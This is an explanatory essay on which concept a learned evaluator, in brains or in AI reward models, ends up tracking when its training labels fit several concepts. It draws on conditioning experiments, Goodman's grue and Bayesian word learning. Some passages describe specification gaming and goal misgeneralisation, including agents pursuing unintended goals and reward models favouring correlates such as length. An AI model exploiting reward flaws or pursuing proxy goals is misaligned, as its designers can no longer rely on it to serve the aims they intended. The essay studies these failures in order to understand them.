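# Which Concept a Learned Evaluator Tracks When Its Training Examples Fit Several

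## What does it mean for training labels to leave a value open?

A learned *evaluator* is a part of a brain or an AI system that has learned from examples to assign value to situations, actions or thoughts. In animals the examples are experiences such as a taste or an injury; in AI systems they are usually rewards or human judgements. A *label* is the training signal for one concrete case, such as "this was sweet", "this hurt" or "this answer was better than that one". Labels cover only a small part of what an evaluator later judges. An adult who touched a hot stove once or twice as a child also has feelings about fire insurance, and a network trained on comparisons between chatbot answers also scores answers that nobody compared.

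An evaluator judges unlabelled cases by the concept it learned from the labelled ones, which nearly always fit more than one concept. The *intended concept* is the one an AI system's designer wants the evaluator to track or, for a brain, the one an observer adopts as the standard. A *correlate* is a different concept that matches the intended one on the training cases. A *diverging case* is one where the two differ. Suppose people reward a chatbot for kind answers, and the kind answers all happen to be warm in tone. Warmth is then a correlate of kindness, and a blunt but kind answer is a diverging case. When several concepts fit all the labels equally well, the labels *underdetermine* the value.

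### Salivating at a menu

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a hypothesis about how brains build evaluators. On this view, the genome specifies circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that produce *innate signals*, such as those for pain and sweetness, while the cortex and several connected regions learn their concepts from scratch during life. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* describes why the genome then cannot hardwire a connection to the neurons for a particular learned concept, such as "menu", because learning determines which neurons, if any, end up storing it.

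Byrnes's solution is a large set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a single innate signal. It receives many context signals from the learned part of the brain, most of them useless for that prediction, and a supervisory signal from the innate circuit, which acts as the label. In the simplest version, context signals that tend to be active a fraction of a second before the label gain influence over the predictor's output, and the rest lose influence.

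Suppose a diner has often eaten fries. Each time, the cortical neurons for "fries" were active before salt and fat reached the tongue and an innate circuit triggered salivation, so the salivation predictor learned to respond to those neurons. Now the word on a menu activates them, the predictor's output rises, and the diner's mouth waters with no food on the table. In Byrnes's model, while the innate circuit has no evidence of its own, it passes the prediction through, and the prediction serves as its own supervisory signal. As long as nothing else changes, there is no error and the predictor doesn't learn. The innate circuit corrects the predictor when it overrides the prediction, because food has come or has failed to come for too long, so even a system with a built-in source of labels receives them sporadically.

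The evidence that thinking about food can make people salivate is reasonably solid. In *Consumption Simulations Induce Salivation to Food Cues*, Keesman, Aarts and colleagues (2016) placed potato chips, bread with cheese, a slice of lemon and a block of wood in front of volunteers, one object at a time. The volunteers ate nothing, and after a minute with each object they spat into a cup so that their saliva could be weighed. In the first experiment, 20 volunteers imagined eating each object and produced the most saliva for the lemon, followed by the chips, the bread and the wood. In the second, half of 60 volunteers imagined eating the objects while the other half only looked, and imagining increased salivation especially for the chips and the lemon. Volunteers could see and smell the food, unlike food on a menu, but the paper also cites earlier findings that imagining a favourite food is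 enough to increase salivation without any sensory exposure. These findings show that a thought can drive an innate response, but other theories predict that too, and none of the findings tests Byrnes's circuit.

Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain, reviews the theory sympathetically in the magazine Asterisk but still calls it "far from validated in its details". His evidence is indirect. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where a complicated innate teaching system would have to be. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which project to different compartments of a learning centre, and this is roughly the wiring that a set of separately supervised predictors would need. Marblestone thinks a proper test would require very large brain-mapping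 projects. The premise that the cortex learns from scratch is also contested. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among its supporters, and Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists among its probable opponents.

The problem of open labels arises whoever is right in that dispute, as long as some learned part is trained on concrete signals. When the diner ate those fries, the neurons for "fries" were active before the taste, but so were the neurons for "something salty", "something fried" and perhaps "this restaurant". All of these concepts predicted salivation. They diverge when the diner gets an unsalted portion, or a salad in the same restaurant, and the past dinners provided no labels for those cases.

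### Scoring a chatbot's answers

The AI counterpart is the *reward model*, a network trained on human preference comparisons to score an AI system's outputs. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard construction, in which developers add a small layer to a language model to turn its final internal state into a single number, then train the whole network to give the preferred answer the higher number. Developers use that number as the reward when they train the chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that adjusts a language model towards answers people prefer.

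The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model of preference. It assigns each item a positive strength $p$, and makes the probability that a judge prefers A to B equal to $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, gives

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, averaged over all comparisons. The loss on a pair is about 0.13 when the model ranks it correctly by 2 points and about 2.13 when the model ranks it wrongly by 2 points.

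The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change any preference probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, states the stronger result that adding a separate constant for each prompt also leaves these probabilities unchanged. Such shifts are fairly harmless when the scores are used only to rank answers to the same prompt.

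A more serious problem is that labels can leave open what the score is made of. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a preference label records which answer won, but not which qualities decided it or how much each one weighed. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of accuracy and length, $r = w_1 \cdot \text{accuracy} + w_2 \cdot \text{length}$, and that in every training pair the more accurate answer is also longer by the same amount on a suitable scale. The difference in score is then $(w_1 + w_2)$ times that amount, so the data constrain only the sum of the weights. Weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) produce identical probabilities and identical loss on every training pair. Now compare an answer that is one unit more accurate with one that is one unit longer. The probability that the more accurate answer is preferred is 0.88 under the first set of weights,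 0.12 under the second and 0.5 under the third.

### Sixty-four rules and two labels

We can count the possible rules exactly in a smaller example, where each case has three yes-or-no features: whether someone does a kind act, whether someone smiles, and whether someone gives praise. There are $2^3 = 8$ possible cases. A rule labels each of the eight cases good or bad, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules.

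In training, the three features always occur together, so the learner sees only the case with all three, labelled good, and the case with none, labelled bad. Those labels fix two of the eight verdicts and leave six free, so $2^6 = 64$ rules fit perfectly. More examples of these two cases, such as a thousand more kind, smiling, praise-filled scenes, would not rule out any of the 64.

Then comes a kind act with neither smile nor praise. Six of the surviving rules show the spread:

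| Rule for "good" | All three features | No features | Kind act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act is kind | good | bad | good |
| Someone smiles | good | bad | bad |
| Someone gives praise | good | bad | bad |
| At least one feature is present | good | bad | good |
| At least two features are present | good | bad | bad |
| An odd number of features is present | good | bad | good |

Of the 64 rules that fit the labels, 32 count the unadorned kind act as good and 32 count it as bad. The split is even because the rules form pairs that agree on the other seven cases and differ on this one. The same is true of each of the other five unlabelled cases. A learner that gave all 64 rules equal weight would therefore stay at even odds on every unlabelled case, however long it trained on the labelled ones.

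Real learners do generalise, so something other than the labels must favour some fitting rules over others. This is the learner's *inductive bias*. Suppose the learner prefers rules that use a single feature. Only three of the 64 fitting rules do: the rules for kindness, smiles and praise. Two of these give the unintended verdict on the kind act alone. A preference for simple rules therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner picks the intended one when rules based on correlated features are just as simple.

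*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that two settings of a neural network's parameters can both perform well on the training data and still behave differently on later data. The setting that training reaches depends on inductive bias and on random effects, such as the parameters' random initialization. Two training runs on the same labels could therefore, in principle, produce networks with different values.

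In the toy case, the features always occur together in training. Real data usually contain a few exceptions, but these may not be enough to stop a learner from relying on a correlate that fits nearly all of the training data. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available as protection. The agent never earned reward for picking up a shield, so in principle it had the information to learn that shields mattered only when monsters were around. But after short training episodes in which monsters were almost always present, it kept collecting too many shields once the monsters were gone.

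### Goodman's grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its most general form, which he called the new riddle of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes a gemmologist who has examined many emeralds before some time $t$ and found all of them green. Define a thing as *grue* if it is examined before $t and green, or is not examined before $t$ and is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, so they fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". Green is the intended concept and grue is a correlate. The first emerald examined after $t$ is the diverging case, because the two hypotheses predict different colours for it. We can define endlessly many other predicates like grue, so no finite set of labels rules out every correlate.

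Goodman argued that we can't rule out grue just because its definition mentions a time and green's does not, since which definition mentions a time depends on the language one starts from. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before $t$, and otherwise green. A speaker whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" has to define "green" as "examined before $t$ and grue, or not so examined and bleen", so for that speaker the definition of green mentions a time. The two languages are symmetrical, so nothing in the form of the words singles out green. The hope that learners will settle on the simplest fitting concept has the same problem, since what counts as simple depends on the building blocks a learner already has.

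Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. People project "green" into the future because they and their predecessors have done so successfully many times, and they have no such record with "grue". This describes how people choose predicates without justifying the choice, so philosophers who want a justification of induction may find it unsatisfying. But a description is the right kind of answer for predicting what a given learner will do, and this one locates the deciding factor in the learner's history.

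Entrenchment rules out "grue", but it does much less to rule out "smile". "Smile" and "praise" are ordinary words with long records of use, just like "kind". Goodman allowed for such ties by calling a hypothesis *nonprojectible* when it and a rival both have support, neither has met a counterexample, and neither has the better entrenched predicate. Most of the correlates that cause trouble in practice are ordinary concepts like these, and a learner could adopt one without doing anything strange.

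### Wrong labels

Underdetermination is easy to confuse with labelling error, but the two have different remedies. Suppose, in the example of the 64 rules, that the labeller sees a smiling swindler and marks the scene as good. That label rules out half of the 64, including the intended rule, "the act is kind", so a learner that fits every label can't learn the intended concept. The remedy is to correct the label. With underdetermination, every label is already correct, but many other concepts fit the labels as well as the intended one does, so rechecking the labels would find nothing to correct.

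In research on AI agents, *specification gaming* means that a system exploits a flaw the designer did not foresee in the specification, usually a reward function. *Goal misgeneralisation* means that a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations although the training reward was correct. Shah and colleagues illustrate goal misgeneralisation with an agent in a simulated landscape that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it had a partner that always took the right order, and the agent learned to follow. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe the reward. When they flipped the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This was not goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's abilities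 broke down and it showed no alternative goal.

In a simulation, the two failures are clearly distinct because the reward function is code that returns an answer for any situation, including those the agent never met in training. Human comparisons have no such code behind them. Calling a set of preference labels correct therefore assumes that the raters would also have judged the diverging cases as intended if they had seen them, which is sometimes false. For example, a rater who likes long answers for their length gives wrong labels, but a rater who cares only about accuracy could make the same choices if the accurate answers happened to be long. In that second case, the labels are correct but leave the value open.

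### Finding out which concept an evaluator tracks

A correlate agrees with the intended concept on the training cases, so an evaluator's performance on similar cases cannot show which of the two it has learned. This is a problem for the most common check in machine learning, which is to train on part of the data and measure accuracy on the rest. If smiles accompany kindness throughout the data, they also do so in the held-out part, and an evaluator that tracks smiles instead of kindness will get every held-out case right.

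A test case can separate only the concepts that disagree about it. If the evaluator approves of the kind act alone, 32 rules remain, including "at least one feature is present" and "an odd number of features is present". Testing a smile alone would distinguish both from a rule that tracks only kindness. Identifying the rule with certainty requires testing all six unlabelled cases, and that number grows quickly as features are added. With ten features, the same two labels would leave 1,022 of the 1,024 possible cases open. An experimenter therefore has to guess which correlates are plausible and build tests for those.

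The alternative is to inspect the evaluator's internals. If inspection showed that its output depends only on the smile input, all six open verdicts would be known at once. This is hard for any sizeable system. Byrnes favours such research but warns, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, against relying on it for brain-like AI. Such a system would hold millions of learned, unlabelled entries, some of which perhaps nobody could describe, and it would keep changing as it learned. Living animals and people are even harder to inspect, so psychologists have mostly had to rely on diverging cases. They present features together in training and then test them separately.

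## In animals and people, which features of an experience gain value?

In a conditioning experiment, a rat might see a light and hear a noise just before each of several shocks. Later the experimenter presents the light and the noise separately and compares how much fear each one produces. The comparison shows how the rat's brain divided the credit for predicting the shocks between the two.

### How cues share the credit

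Psychologists call features like the light and the noise *cues*. The best-known account of how cues share credit is a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. *How common is a common error term?* gives it in this form:

$$\Delta V = \alpha \beta \left(\lambda - \sum V\right)$$

$V$ is the strength of a cue's association with the outcome, which we can treat as the cue's learned value, and $\Delta V$ is the change in that value on one trial. $\lambda$ is the total value the outcome can support, and $\sum V$ is the sum of the values of all the cues present. The bracket is therefore a prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the animal expected from all the cues together. $\alpha$ is a learning rate that depends on the cue and is higher for more noticeable (more *salient*) cues, and $\beta$ is a learning rate that depends on the outcome.

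Earlier rules computed a separate error for each cue. As *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* explains, Rescorla and Wagner instead summed the cues' predictions and computed one error per trial from the total. The sum is important because it makes cues compete for a limited amount of value.

Suppose a light with a salience of 0.4 and a noise with a salience of 0.1 always occur together, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are both 1. The light and the noise each start with a value of zero.

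| | Error at start of trial | Value of light after trial | Value of noise after trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Trial 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Trial 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The noise would have reached a value of 1 with enough training on its own. When it is presented with the light, its value stops at 0.2, an effect psychologists call *overshadowing*. The labels fix only the sum of the two values, as they did with the weights on accuracy and length. The split of 0.8 and 0.2 comes from the learner, because the light gains value four times as fast as the noise until the error reaches zero.

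Suppose a child always sees kindness and smiles together, and smiles are four times as salient. By the same arithmetic, smiles end up with 0.8 of the value, and a kind act without a smile evokes only 0.2. More kind acts with smiles would not change this, because the child already predicts their value perfectly.

The order of experience can matter more than salience. Suppose the experimenter first trains the rat with the noise alone until the noise's value reaches 1, then adds the light. The noise already fully predicts the shock, so the error is zero and the light gains no value, although it is the more salient cue. This is called *blocking*. If the early training stops when the noise is at 0.9, the two cues share the remaining 0.1 in proportion to their saliences, and the light ends at 0.08. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (2026) illustrates the point with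 a squirrel that finds fallen fruit near a tree with a distinctive shape and, in some seasons, a strong smell. A squirrel that first finds the tree in a season when it has no smell learns to use the shape. It doesn't learn to follow the smell when that appears later, so it ignores the smell even when the shape is out of sight.

Under the same rule, a good outcome can also reduce a cue's value. If two cues have each reached 1 separately, together they predict 2. When the usual outcome follows, the error is −1, and with equal saliences both cues fall to 0.5. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment in which Rescorla observed such a fall, called *overexpectation*. It also describes trials in which the outcome follows cue A alone but not A and B together. B then acquires a negative value, which is −1 if A has reached 1. Trials like these are labelled diverging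 cases, and they can give different values to two cues that would stay tied after any number of identical joint trials.

### How reliable is blocking?

Leon Kamin discovered blocking in rats in the late 1960s, and his discovery was one of the main reasons the rule was later developed. One group of rats first learned that a single cue predicted the outcome, then received training with that cue and a second one together. A comparison group received only the joint training. Both groups experienced the second cue with the outcome equally often, but the rats with the earlier training responded far less to the second cue. Kamin concluded that animals learn when an outcome surprises them, and that pairing alone isn't enough.

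Blocking may also explain some gaps in people's knowledge. In many buildings, an arriving lift plays a sound that indicates whether it is going up or down. *Ears Wide Shut* reports that none of more than 1,100 people had ever noticed this, though on average they took a lift at least once every two weeks. It offers blocking as one possible explanation. If a rider already knows the direction from a lit arrow, for example, there is no prediction error left for the sound to reduce. But people may just not attend to lift sounds, and a survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

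The laboratory evidence for blocking has become less secure than textbooks suggest. In *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016) reported 15 experiments on rodents, none of which produced blocking. According to the team's reply, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, the psychologist Fabian Soto objected that newer theories of learning predict little or no blocking when both cues come through the same sense, as they did in 10 of the 15 experiments. That objection seems reasonable for those 10, but it doesn't explain the other five. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, suggests that the salience of the cues, the use of several test trials, and reliance on a single control procedure may also explain the failures.

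Results in people are mixed too. In *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* (2023), 200 people learned which cues went with an allergy. They gave blocked cues an average allergy rating of 0.55, against 0.61 for comparison cues. The difference is in the direction blocking predicts and is statistically significant, but it is only 0.15 standard deviations. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* (2025) found no blocking when healthy adults learned to navigate a virtual water maze, but all the landmarks were visual, so Soto's objection applies again.

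Overshadowing also depends on the training conditions. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) cite animal experiments in which it weakened with longer training, longer cues, shorter gaps between trials, or a looser link between cue and outcome. The effect of longer training is hard to reconcile with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, under which the weaker cue should stay at 0.2 once the error is gone.

I would not reject the rule on this evidence, and few psychologists have. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) still credits it with explaining both effects.

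Nobody can yet specify the conditions for blocking well enough to rely on it. When a learner already values a correlate of the intended concept, the concept may later gain no value or a lot. Similarly, AI agents sometimes keep a goal they acquired early even when later rewards would support another.

### Taste goes with nausea

Whether a cue gains value depends on what it predicts, as well as on how salient it is and when it arrived. John Garcia and Robert Koelling (1966) showed this by giving thirsty rats sweet water that came with a flash of light and a noise. Some rats then received shocks and others became ill. As Garcia (1981) recounts, the shocked rats went on to avoid water that came with the light and noise but not sweet water, while the ill rats did the reverse. The team then repeated the experiment with the size and taste of food pellets as the cues. Shock made the rats avoid pellets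 of a particular size, and illness made them avoid pellets with a particular taste.

Salience alone can't produce this pattern. If taste has a higher $\alpha$ than light and noise, it should gain more associative strength than they do, whichever punishment follows. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help, because it scales learning about every cue equally. The rule needs a separate learning rate for each pairing of cue and outcome, high for taste with illness and low for taste with shock.

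*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a history by a researcher whose laboratory followed up the work, notes that the original experiment lacked important controls, which later studies supplied. The rats' tendency to associate tastes with stomach trouble is very probably innate. Adult rats could have learned it from a lifetime of tasting food before digesting it, but in 1982 Gemberling and Domjan found a similar selectivity in one-day-old rats.

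Innate biases between senses and outcomes give evolution a way to steer what an evaluator learns without specifying any particular concept. Under Byrnes's hypothesis, the genome could do this by connecting the nausea predictor mainly to taste inputs. But taste and sound enter the brain along fixed routes, unlike a learned concept such as "fairness". So Garcia's rat experiments are good evidence for innate biases between senses and outcomes, but much weaker evidence for such biases between abstract concepts and outcomes.

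### From a word to its meaning

Someone who hears the word "surf" before a loud buzzer could come to react to the word's sound or to its meaning. Testing them with "serf", which sounds the same, and "wave", which has a similar meaning, can distinguish the two. In 1939 Gregory Razran reported that people he had conditioned to salivate to four words also salivated to words that sounded the same, and salivated more to words that meant the same.

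Riess (1940), in *Semantic conditioning involving the galvanic skin reflex*, repeated the experiment with the same words but used a buzzer instead of food and measured the skin's electrical response instead of saliva. The volunteers were students at Hunter College in New York. Riess paired each word with the buzzer until the word alone evoked a response at least three times as large as it had originally on three of four successive trials, then presented its homophone and synonym five times each.

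| Trained word, homophone, synonym | Students | Gain for trained word | Gain for homophone | Gain for synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| style, stile, fashion | 4 | 633% | 33% | 33% |
| freeze, frieze, chill | 6 | 220% | 140% | 190% |
| surf, serf, wave | 7 | 255% | 76% | 147% |
| urn, earn, vase | 9 | 276% | 129% | 194% |

Responses to the synonyms rose by 141% on average, and responses to the homophones by 94.5%. Synonyms gained more in three of the four sets and tied with homophones in the other, but the homophones' gain was still substantial. The groups were tiny, and Riess did not report the responses to unrelated words after the training, so some of the gain may be general jumpiness in people who had been listening to a buzzer. This weakens the absolute figures more than the comparison between synonyms and homophones.

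Luria and Vinogradova (1959), in *An objective investigation of the dynamics of semantic systems*, did include unrelated words. They recorded how blood vessels in the finger and head reacted to words. These vessels react to anything new and stop once it becomes familiar. Ten schoolchildren aged 11 to 15 listened to Russian words until the reaction faded, and were then told to press a button whenever they heard *koshka* (cat). Their finger vessels then contracted at "cat", and also at "kitten", "mouse", "dog" and "animal", although the children did not press the button for these. The vessels did not react to "glass" or "pencil", or to *kroshka* (crumb) and *okoshko* (window), which resemble *koshka* only in sound.

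The balance between sound and meaning depended on the learner. Luria and Vinogradova also tested 15 pupils with intellectual disabilities, aged 13 to 17, at a special school. Those with milder disabilities reacted to both kinds of word, quickly to similar sounds and up to seven or eight seconds later to related meanings. Those with more severe disabilities reacted mostly to sounds. The same label can also attach to different features in the same person on the same day. One older pupil reacted to meaning in the morning and to sound after six hours of lessons.

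The button made "cat" important, which isn't quite the same as giving it value. A second experiment came closer by giving seven adults a painful electric current after the word *skripka* (violin). The researchers could distinguish pain reactions from attention because pain constricts the blood vessels of both the hand and the head, while attention alone constricts those of the hand and widens those of the head. The full pain reaction took 18 to 25 pairings to appear. It then also occurred in response to "violinist", "bow", "string", "mandolin" and "double bass", none of which had been paired with a shock. "Accordion", "drum", "sonata" and "concert" evoked only attention, as did *skrepka* (paper clip) in some cases. "Cupboard" and "boot" evoked neither reaction.

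As the sessions went on, this spread shrank until only "violin" evoked any reaction. A simpler reading than Luria and Vinogradova's, which treats the narrowing as a natural stage of learning, is that every test of "mandolin" without a shock also labeled mandolins as safe, and these labels accumulated. A shock or two paired with "guitar" or "mandolin" brought the whole pattern back, including the reactions to words outside the new pairing, while a shock paired with "cow" did not. This suggests that the adults still had the wider concept available and that a second example from the same family was enough to reinstate it.

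When the researchers asked afterwards, most people could not say which words had affected them. One scientist thought the words had come "without any system". People's reports may therefore be a poor guide to which concept their evaluators track.

It is also unclear whether the spread followed meaning. Cats and dogs are both animals, but people also readily say "dog" when they hear "cat", so either link could explain why a response spreads from one word to the other. In her thesis, Jean Judson Smith found no relationship between the spread of a conditioned response and how similar the words were in connotation, and concluded that the spread may depend on how often people associate one word with another. An evaluator that spreads value along habitual associations would often agree with one that uses concepts, but it would go wrong on things that people often mention together but that differ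 in the way that matters.

### Fear of a whole category

Pictures make the role of categories easier to test, because when each picture is shown only once, nobody can do well by remembering individual pictures. In *Role of conceptual knowledge in learning and retention of conditioned fear*, Dunsmoor, Martin and LaBar (2011) showed 26 volunteers pictures of 40 animals and 40 tools, each only once, and analysed the data of 24. For half of the volunteers, 20 of the 40 animal pictures came with a shock to the wrist, and no tool picture did. For the other half, the roles were reversed. Within the first 20 pictures, volunteers expected shocks more for the category paired with shocks, and over the whole session they also sweated more when they saw pictures from it.

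In a surprise memory test the next day, volunteers recognised more pictures from the dangerous category, and the advantage was no smaller for pictures that had come without a shock. Recognition, too, seems to have depended more on whether a picture showed an animal (or a tool) than on whether a shock had followed it.

Other concepts besides "animal" also fitted the examples. Dunsmoor and colleagues acknowledge that pictures of tools often contain more straight lines than pictures of animals, and they could reduce this problem only by choosing varied examples, such as fish, birds and insects. *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction* (2014) avoided the problem by first teaching people two new categories of arbitrary figures. Shocks then followed one figure from one category, and people also expected shocks and sweated more when they saw the rest of that category. Visual similarity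 can't easily explain their response to the other figures. But neither experiment separates "animal" from "living thing", because neither included plants.

How far the fear spreads seems to depend on the variety of the examples. In *We have nothing to fear but everything*, one group received shocks with pictures of bananas and another with pictures of various fruits. Neither group received shocks with vegetables. When both groups then saw new fruits and vegetables without shocks, the sweating response fell in the banana group but persisted in the fruit group, which also responded more to vegetables, even though it had been given labels that marked them as safe. This surprised the researchers, because people who learn a concept from examples usually settle on the narrowest category that fits.

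Which examples are paired with the shock might also matter. People extend a new fact about a typical bird, such as a sparrow, to other birds more readily than a fact about an atypical one, such as a penguin. *Stimulus Typicality Determines How Broadly Fear Is Generalized*, by Dunsmoor and Murphy (2014), reported a similar pattern for fear, which spread more from typical animals to atypical ones than in reverse. If that is right, it would be useful to anyone choosing training examples.

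The finding has not held up well. The original study had 37 participants, and the asymmetry appeared in their sweating but not in their stated expectations. A 2021 study by Wong and Beckers with 96 participants found an asymmetry in expectations but not in sweating, and only among the less anxious participants. *Bitten by the Dog, Afraid of the Hedgehog* (Zaman, Wester and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered replication with 74 participants. Half received shocks with typical members of a category, such as pigeons and sparrows, and were then tested on atypical ones, such as emus and penguins. The other half had the reverse. The replication found no asymmetry in either measure. For sweating, the data favoured no effect over an effect by a factor of at least 30 in the main analysis. For expectations, the factor was only about 2, which is weak evidence.

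In the same replication, participants expected shocks more for new members of the dangerous category than for new members of the safe one, but they did not sweat detectably more. Dunsmoor and colleagues had found both effects in 2011, but their volunteers saw 20 different pictures with shocks, compared with three in the replication, and kept receiving shocks throughout. Either difference could explain the discrepancy. It is also possible that a person has more than one evaluator for the same danger, and that these evaluators extrapolate differently from the same labels.

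### Some people find a rule and others go by resemblance

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same examples, and averages can hide this. In an experiment that David Shanks and Richard Darby published in 1998, people learned which foods gave an imaginary patient an allergic reaction. Some pairs of foods had the opposite effect from their ingredients. Two foods that each caused a reaction were harmless together, and two that were each harmless caused a reaction together. People also learned that two other foods each caused a reaction, but never saw those two combined. When tested on that pair, people who had learned the training cases well tended to apply the pattern and predict that it would be harmless. Those who had learned them less well tended to predict a reaction, because each food caused one on its own.

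Everyone got the same labels, but the new pair showed that people had formed two different concepts from them. Peter Lovibond's group found a similar split with colours. Some people reported a rule about direction, and their expectation of the outcome kept rising for colours beyond the one that had signalled it. Others went by similarity, and their expectation peaked near the familiar colour and fell on both sides. Averaging the two groups together might produce a gradient that describes hardly anyone in either.

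The simple Rescorla–Wagner rule also cannot learn the pattern of opposites. It adds the values of individual foods, so if each food has a value of 1, the pair must have a value of 2, and no amount of training can bring that to 0 while leaving the single foods at 1. Adding a separate cue for the combination, with a value of −2, fixes the training cases, but that cue applies to only one pair. The people who applied the pattern to foods they had never seen together must have learned something more general.

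### Value also changes which features people use

In all of these experiments, learners start with features or categories and attach value to them. Value can also influence which features or categories learners use. Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, asked 33 volunteers to work out which of two fruits various Pac-Man-like characters preferred. The characters were red or green, had horizontal or vertical stripes, and faced left or right, which makes eight combinations. In each block of trials, only two of the three features determined the preference. Volunteers knew this, but not which two.

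The researchers compared two models of how a volunteer might learn. The first keeps a separate value for each fruit with each of the eight characters, so learning about a green, vertically striped character facing left doesn't change its values for the same character facing right. The second ignores the irrelevant feature and has only four cases to learn. Both can reach perfect scores, but the second does so sooner because it extrapolates. The second model described behaviour better in 212 of 449 blocks, or 47%. Most volunteers behaved like the first model in their first block and like the second in their last, so they had learned to abstract during the session.

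Brain scans linked this shift to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain whose activity tracks how valuable things are. It was more active when volunteers used the four-case strategy, and its coupling with the visual cortex was stronger when a character predicted a higher reward. These findings are correlations, so they don't establish whether value causes abstraction.

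To test that, 22 of the volunteers came back for two sessions in the scanner, where they earned money by making a disc on a screen grow. They did not know that the disc's size depended on how closely activity in their visual cortex matched the pattern for one feature, such as a colour. Each then played 16 more blocks outside the scanner. The rewarded feature was relevant in eight of these blocks and irrelevant in the other eight. Across the group, the four-case strategy described behaviour better in 123 of the 176 blocks where the feature was relevant (70%) and in 90 of the 176 where it was irrelevant (51%).

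This is the most direct evidence here that value helps determine which features a person's concepts are built from. But the sessions also gave volunteers practice at activating the pattern, and comparing the two kinds of block can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of reward. If reward was responsible, early labels would both attach value to concepts and make some features more likely to enter the concepts that later labels are attached to. This would be another way for the order of experience to shape what a person ends up valuing.

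### The distance to a value such as justice

Cortese and colleagues think the brain probably uses much the same procedure for more complex ideas, but they describe their own task as one of the lowest levels of abstraction. Stripes, colours, animals and violins are all much less abstract than justice. People also had the concept of an animal before these experiments, so they only had to learn to associate it with shocks. A child who learns about justice from quarrels over toys and sweets is probably still forming the concept while it gains value. The closest laboratory case is the study with newly taught categories of figures, but the experimenters taught the categories before they added the shocks.

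The measurements also have limits. Sweating at a picture of a dog shows that someone expects a shock, but that person may like dogs and have no reason to avoid them once the electrodes are removed. Caring about justice includes caring about outcomes that bring the person no reward or punishment, such as a stranger's fate in a court case. None of these experiments measured that kind of concern, and an evaluator could predict personal consequences well yet give no weight to such outcomes.

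Justice also depends on relations between features more than on the features themselves. Suppose two people share a payment, and a split is just when one of them gets more if and only if that person did more of the work. Getting more is then just when the person did more and unjust when they didn't. Adding separate values for "did more" and "got more" cannot classify all four combinations correctly, for the same reason that it fails on the pairs of foods. People can learn such relations, as Shanks and Darby's better learners did, but many people in that experiment saw the same examples and did not.

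Finally, an experimenter who tests for fear of animals knows which pictures show animals, but reasonable observers disagree about what is just in the cases that would separate justice from its correlates. For example, they disagree about whether an equal split is fair when one person needs the money more. An experiment could still find out how a person's evaluator judges such a case, but someone would have to choose the intended concept of justice before anyone could call that judgment right or wrong.

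## Which rule do people infer from a handful of examples?

Children learn some of their values from tastes, pains and rewards, and some from adults who tell them when someone has broken a rule. Each remark labels one concrete case, and the child has to work out how far the rule extends. Someone learning a new word has the same problem, and the best-developed account of how people solve it comes from research on word learning.

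### The size principle

Suppose someone points to a dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word could mean dalmatian, dog or animal. If the person then calls two more dalmatians feps, all three meanings still fit, but most people would now guess that the word means dalmatian, because three dalmatians would be an odd coincidence if it meant dog.

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, turn this intuition into a calculation. The learner has a set of hypotheses about the word's meaning and gives each hypothesis $h$ a *prior* probability, $p(h)$, before seeing any examples. After seeing examples $X$, the learner updates to a *posterior* probability:

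$$p(h \mid X) \propto p(X \mid h)\,p(h)$$

The term $p(X \mid h)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability of getting those examples if $h$ is right. If the speaker picks each example at random from everything the word covers, a concept with $|h|$ members gives each one a probability of $1/|h|$. For $n$ examples that all belong to the concept, the likelihood is therefore

$$p(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

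It is zero if any example falls outside the concept. This formula, the *size principle*, favours smaller concepts, and does so more strongly with each additional example.

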